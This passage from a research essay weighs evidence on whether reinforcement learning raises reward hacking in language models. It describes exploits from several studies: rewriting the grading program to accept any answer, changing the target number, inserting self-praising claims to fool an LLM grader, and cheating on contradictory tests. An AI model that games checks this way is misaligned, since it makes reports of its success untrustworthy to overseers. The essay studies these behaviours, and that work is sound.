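Using pairs rather than episodes as the unit lets the test account for chance differences between training runs, because every pair involves different runs and those differences add to the scatter among pairs. To show that reasoning models usually exploit more than their siblings, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues need more pairs rather than several seeds of QwQ-32B.

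The four pairs are not fully independent, though. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned the Think-SFT model on traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning models in two other pairs. If R1 has an unusual tendency to exploit, it could raise the rate in the DeepSeek pair and also affect the Olmo pair, probably by raising the Olmo comparison model's rate.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 also differ in more than reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe R1 as trained from V3, but *DeepSeek-R1* states that its developers trained it from V3-Base and used supervised fine-tuning twice, the second time on about 800,000 examples. Both models therefore learned from examples and from reward, in different proportions and from different data.

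R1's rate was 56% above V3's in this study, while R1-Zero's was 23 times V3's on the Reward Hacking Benchmark. R1's supervised and safety training might explain some of that contrast, but so might differences between the studies' tasks, since neither study tested both R1 and R1-Zero.

### More willing or more able?

A model can exploit a task only if it gets far enough to have the opportunity. Its exploit rate is the probability of reaching that point times the probability of exploiting the task once there. Suppose a model reaches that point in 40% of episodes and exploits the task in half of those, for an exploit rate of 20%. If training raises the share of episodes that reach that point to 80%, the exploit rate doubles to 40%, even if the model is no more likely to exploit the task when it can.

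Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that some comparison models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, and so could not exploit them. This limitation may be strongest in programming, where a model must solve the rest of the problem before special-casing the wrong test helps it. Across the pairs, exploit rates rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This fits the idea that models learned to exploit from flawed coding graders during training, but also the simpler explanation that reasoning models are better at coding.

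The 43% is therefore more informative about willingness. Several of the other settings require little skill. In one, the model is told which wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will score highest. But two of these settings measure small effects inaccurately. In the customer-service setting, for example, the exploit rate is how much more often the model withholds the rating link from angry customers than from friendly ones, with negative differences set to zero. If a model withholds the link from 20% of both groups, the true difference is zero. With 100 conversations per group, the measured rate would still average about 2.3%, because setting negative differences to zero removes only the negative errors.

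Longer reasoning before an answer could also raise exploitation, even without a difference in training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared six commercial models at low and high reasoning effort, and all six exploited more overall at high effort. However, the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model exploited less at high effort in at least one setting. In most of the four pairs, only one model normally reasons at length, so reasoning during the test may explain part of the increase.

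### The closest match to imitation against reward

The Olmo pair avoids that last problem because both models write out their reasoning. Think-SFT learned by imitating reasoning traces. *Olmo 3* describes two more training stages that turned Think-SFT into Think. The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), used pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The second, reinforcement learning, rewarded the model based on checks such as whether a math answer was correct.

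This is the closest of the four pairs to a comparison between training by imitation and training by reward, and it has the smallest increase, 32%. It covers only seven settings because the Olmo models had not learned to use the tools that data entry requires. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues find the small increase unsurprising because Think-SFT had already learned from models trained with reinforcement learning.

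Comparing the pair cannot separate the effect of DPO from that of reinforcement learning. Think also had more training in total, and a model that continued supervised fine-tuning for the same amount of computing might also have changed. Researchers could separate some of these stages without training new models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that has published checkpoints after each of the three stages. Olmo 3's developers also published models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with separate versions for math, code, instruction-following and general tasks. Comparing these with Think-SFT would contrast reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point, although still with one run of each.

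### When the traces contain exploits

Countdown-Code shows that the result of a comparison's distillation arm depends heavily on the traces the model is trained on. In this environment, a model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the program that checks the solution. The reward depends only on whether the check passes, but the researchers can also verify the arithmetic, so they know exactly which successes are exploits.

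Researchers trained eight Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, and two learned to exploit. They then fine-tuned the models on a teacher's traces, about 1.2% of which contained exploits, before applying reinforcement learning. This time, most of them learned to exploit.

Each model appears to have had one run per condition, so a change in any one model might be due to the seed rather than distillation. Having eight models reduces this risk somewhat. If six exploited after distillation, including the two that did before, four models would have changed, all in the same direction, and an exact test would give p = 0.125. If all eight exploited after distillation, p would be 0.031. Six of the eight are Qwen models, so the eight results are less independent than results from unrelated models would be.

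The two models' exploits differed, which is further evidence that the traces mattered. Qwen2.5-3B learned to exploit from reward alone, and in every exploit it changed the target number to one it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit only after distillation, and it nearly always rewrote the checking program to accept any answer. Its exploit rate was 85% with random sampling and 96% when it always chose the most probable token, compared with about 60% for Qwen2.5-3B in both cases.

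A small number of examples can have this effect because they remove the need to discover the exploit. Suppose a distilled model reproduces exploits at the 1.2% rate found in its data. With 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each, about three attempts per step would contain an exploit from the first step. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the exploits that took over earned about that many rewards per step.

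Developers could easily introduce this much contamination without noticing. Suppose a teacher solves 40% of problems honestly and exploits the grader in another 0.5% of attempts. If the developers keep only passing traces, the share with exploits rises to 0.5/40.5, or 1.2%, similar to the share in Countdown-Code. To rule out contamination of 1.2% or more with 95% confidence, researchers would have to check about 250 randomly chosen traces and find no exploits.

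In a comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning, the distilled models may exploit more than models trained on reward alone if their traces contain exploits, but may hardly exploit at all if the traces are clean. If the reinforcement-learning arm also starts from distilled models, as is common, both arms inherit any exploits in the traces, but only the reinforcement-learning arm is rewarded for them. The difference between the arms would then measure how much reinforcement learning amplifies exploitation learned through distillation.

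Training a model on traces can prepare it for exploitation even if the traces are not exploits themselves. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained models to answer science questions, with another language model grading the answers against a list of requirements. One model first imitated a teacher's answers, which were written to satisfy those requirements. The other first went through on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each token. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for phrases that praised the answer or claimed it met the requirements flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's.

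Just over half of the first model's apparent success depended on those claims. When the grader was told to give no credit for them, that model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Both models were trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so a study that classified training only as "imitation" or "reward" would have put them in the same group.

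Reinforcement learning can very consistently amplify an exploit that a model already uses often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started with a fine-tuned model and a flawed grader, which accepted 69.5% of the model's answers although only 30.5% were correct. After reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers and only 2.2% were correct. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, with an increase in all five seeds. A sign test on five seeds gives p = 0.063, but the change is so large that the consistency is still convincing. Because more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before reinforcement learning, the experiment provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning would find a rare exploit.

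### How much agreement across developers can show

Thaman argues that the DeepSeek result is unlikely to be specific to one company, because models from three other companies show the same pattern on the benchmark. At OpenAI, the rate is 0.9% for GPT-4o and between 6.8% and 11.8% for four reasoning models. At Google, it is 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At Anthropic, it is 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Thaman considers closer to a pure reasoning model. Thaman notes that this agreement does not rule out differences in capability or training data as explanations.

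The agreement looks stronger when the two studies are combined. Counting DeepSeek once, they include pairs from seven developers, and the difference is in the same direction for all seven. A two-sided sign test gives p = 2/2⁷ ≈ 0.016. Random variation between training runs is therefore a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though it could explain any single pair.

However, the sign test rejects only the hypothesis that each pair is equally likely to go either way. Any factor that usually accompanies reinforcement learning could shift the odds in all seven pairs. If greater capability alone made exploitation rise in 90% of such pairs, all seven would show a rise 48% of the time, even if reward had no separate effect. Including more developers makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out causes they all share.

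By Thaman's definition, the Claude 4.5 models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash were all trained partly with reinforcement learning, so none of these pairs compares a model that had reinforcement learning with one that had none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also newer than 3.7 Sonnet, so its lower rate could be because Anthropic had become better at preventing exploits. Choosing different models, or a different one to call the reasoning model, could have changed the result for that pair.

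Capability is a plausible shared cause, but its effect seems to depend on what researchers measure. In three of Thaman's four comparisons, the models that exploited more also completed more tasks. In the Claude comparison, the model without exploits had a success rate of 86.2%, compared with 84.0% for the other. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, which is the benchmark's measure of reward hacking. A weak model can also have a large gap because its code does not generalize, so this measure includes some failures that are not reward hacking. Still, the result shows that adjusting for capability could either shrink or enlarge the estimated effect of training.

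Finding a baseline model without earlier reinforcement learning is also getting harder. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of how reward hacking develops, used Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B because a newer model's earlier training could interact with the hacking under study or hide it. Both models predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The same concern applies to Countdown-Code, where some of the starting models were from the newer Qwen3 family.

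Changing only the training tasks gives more direct evidence about the cause. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to two models that had learned to follow a set of rules, one with the rules simply assigned and the other with reasons based on values. It then tested them on programming problems that can be passed only by cheating, because the tests contradict the instructions. Both models rarely cheated before reinforcement learning. After training on deliberately exploitable tasks, the first cheated 52% of the time and the second 13%. After training on ordinary coding tasks, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%, and both models cheated less on a second benchmark of this kind than they had before training.

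These results suggest that loopholes in the training tasks matter more than the use of reward itself. They also help explain how seven developers could see similar increases, if all of them trained on coding tasks with some exploitable graders. But exploitable tasks raised the cheating rate about a hundredfold over ordinary tasks in the model with assigned rules, and only about twofold in the other model.
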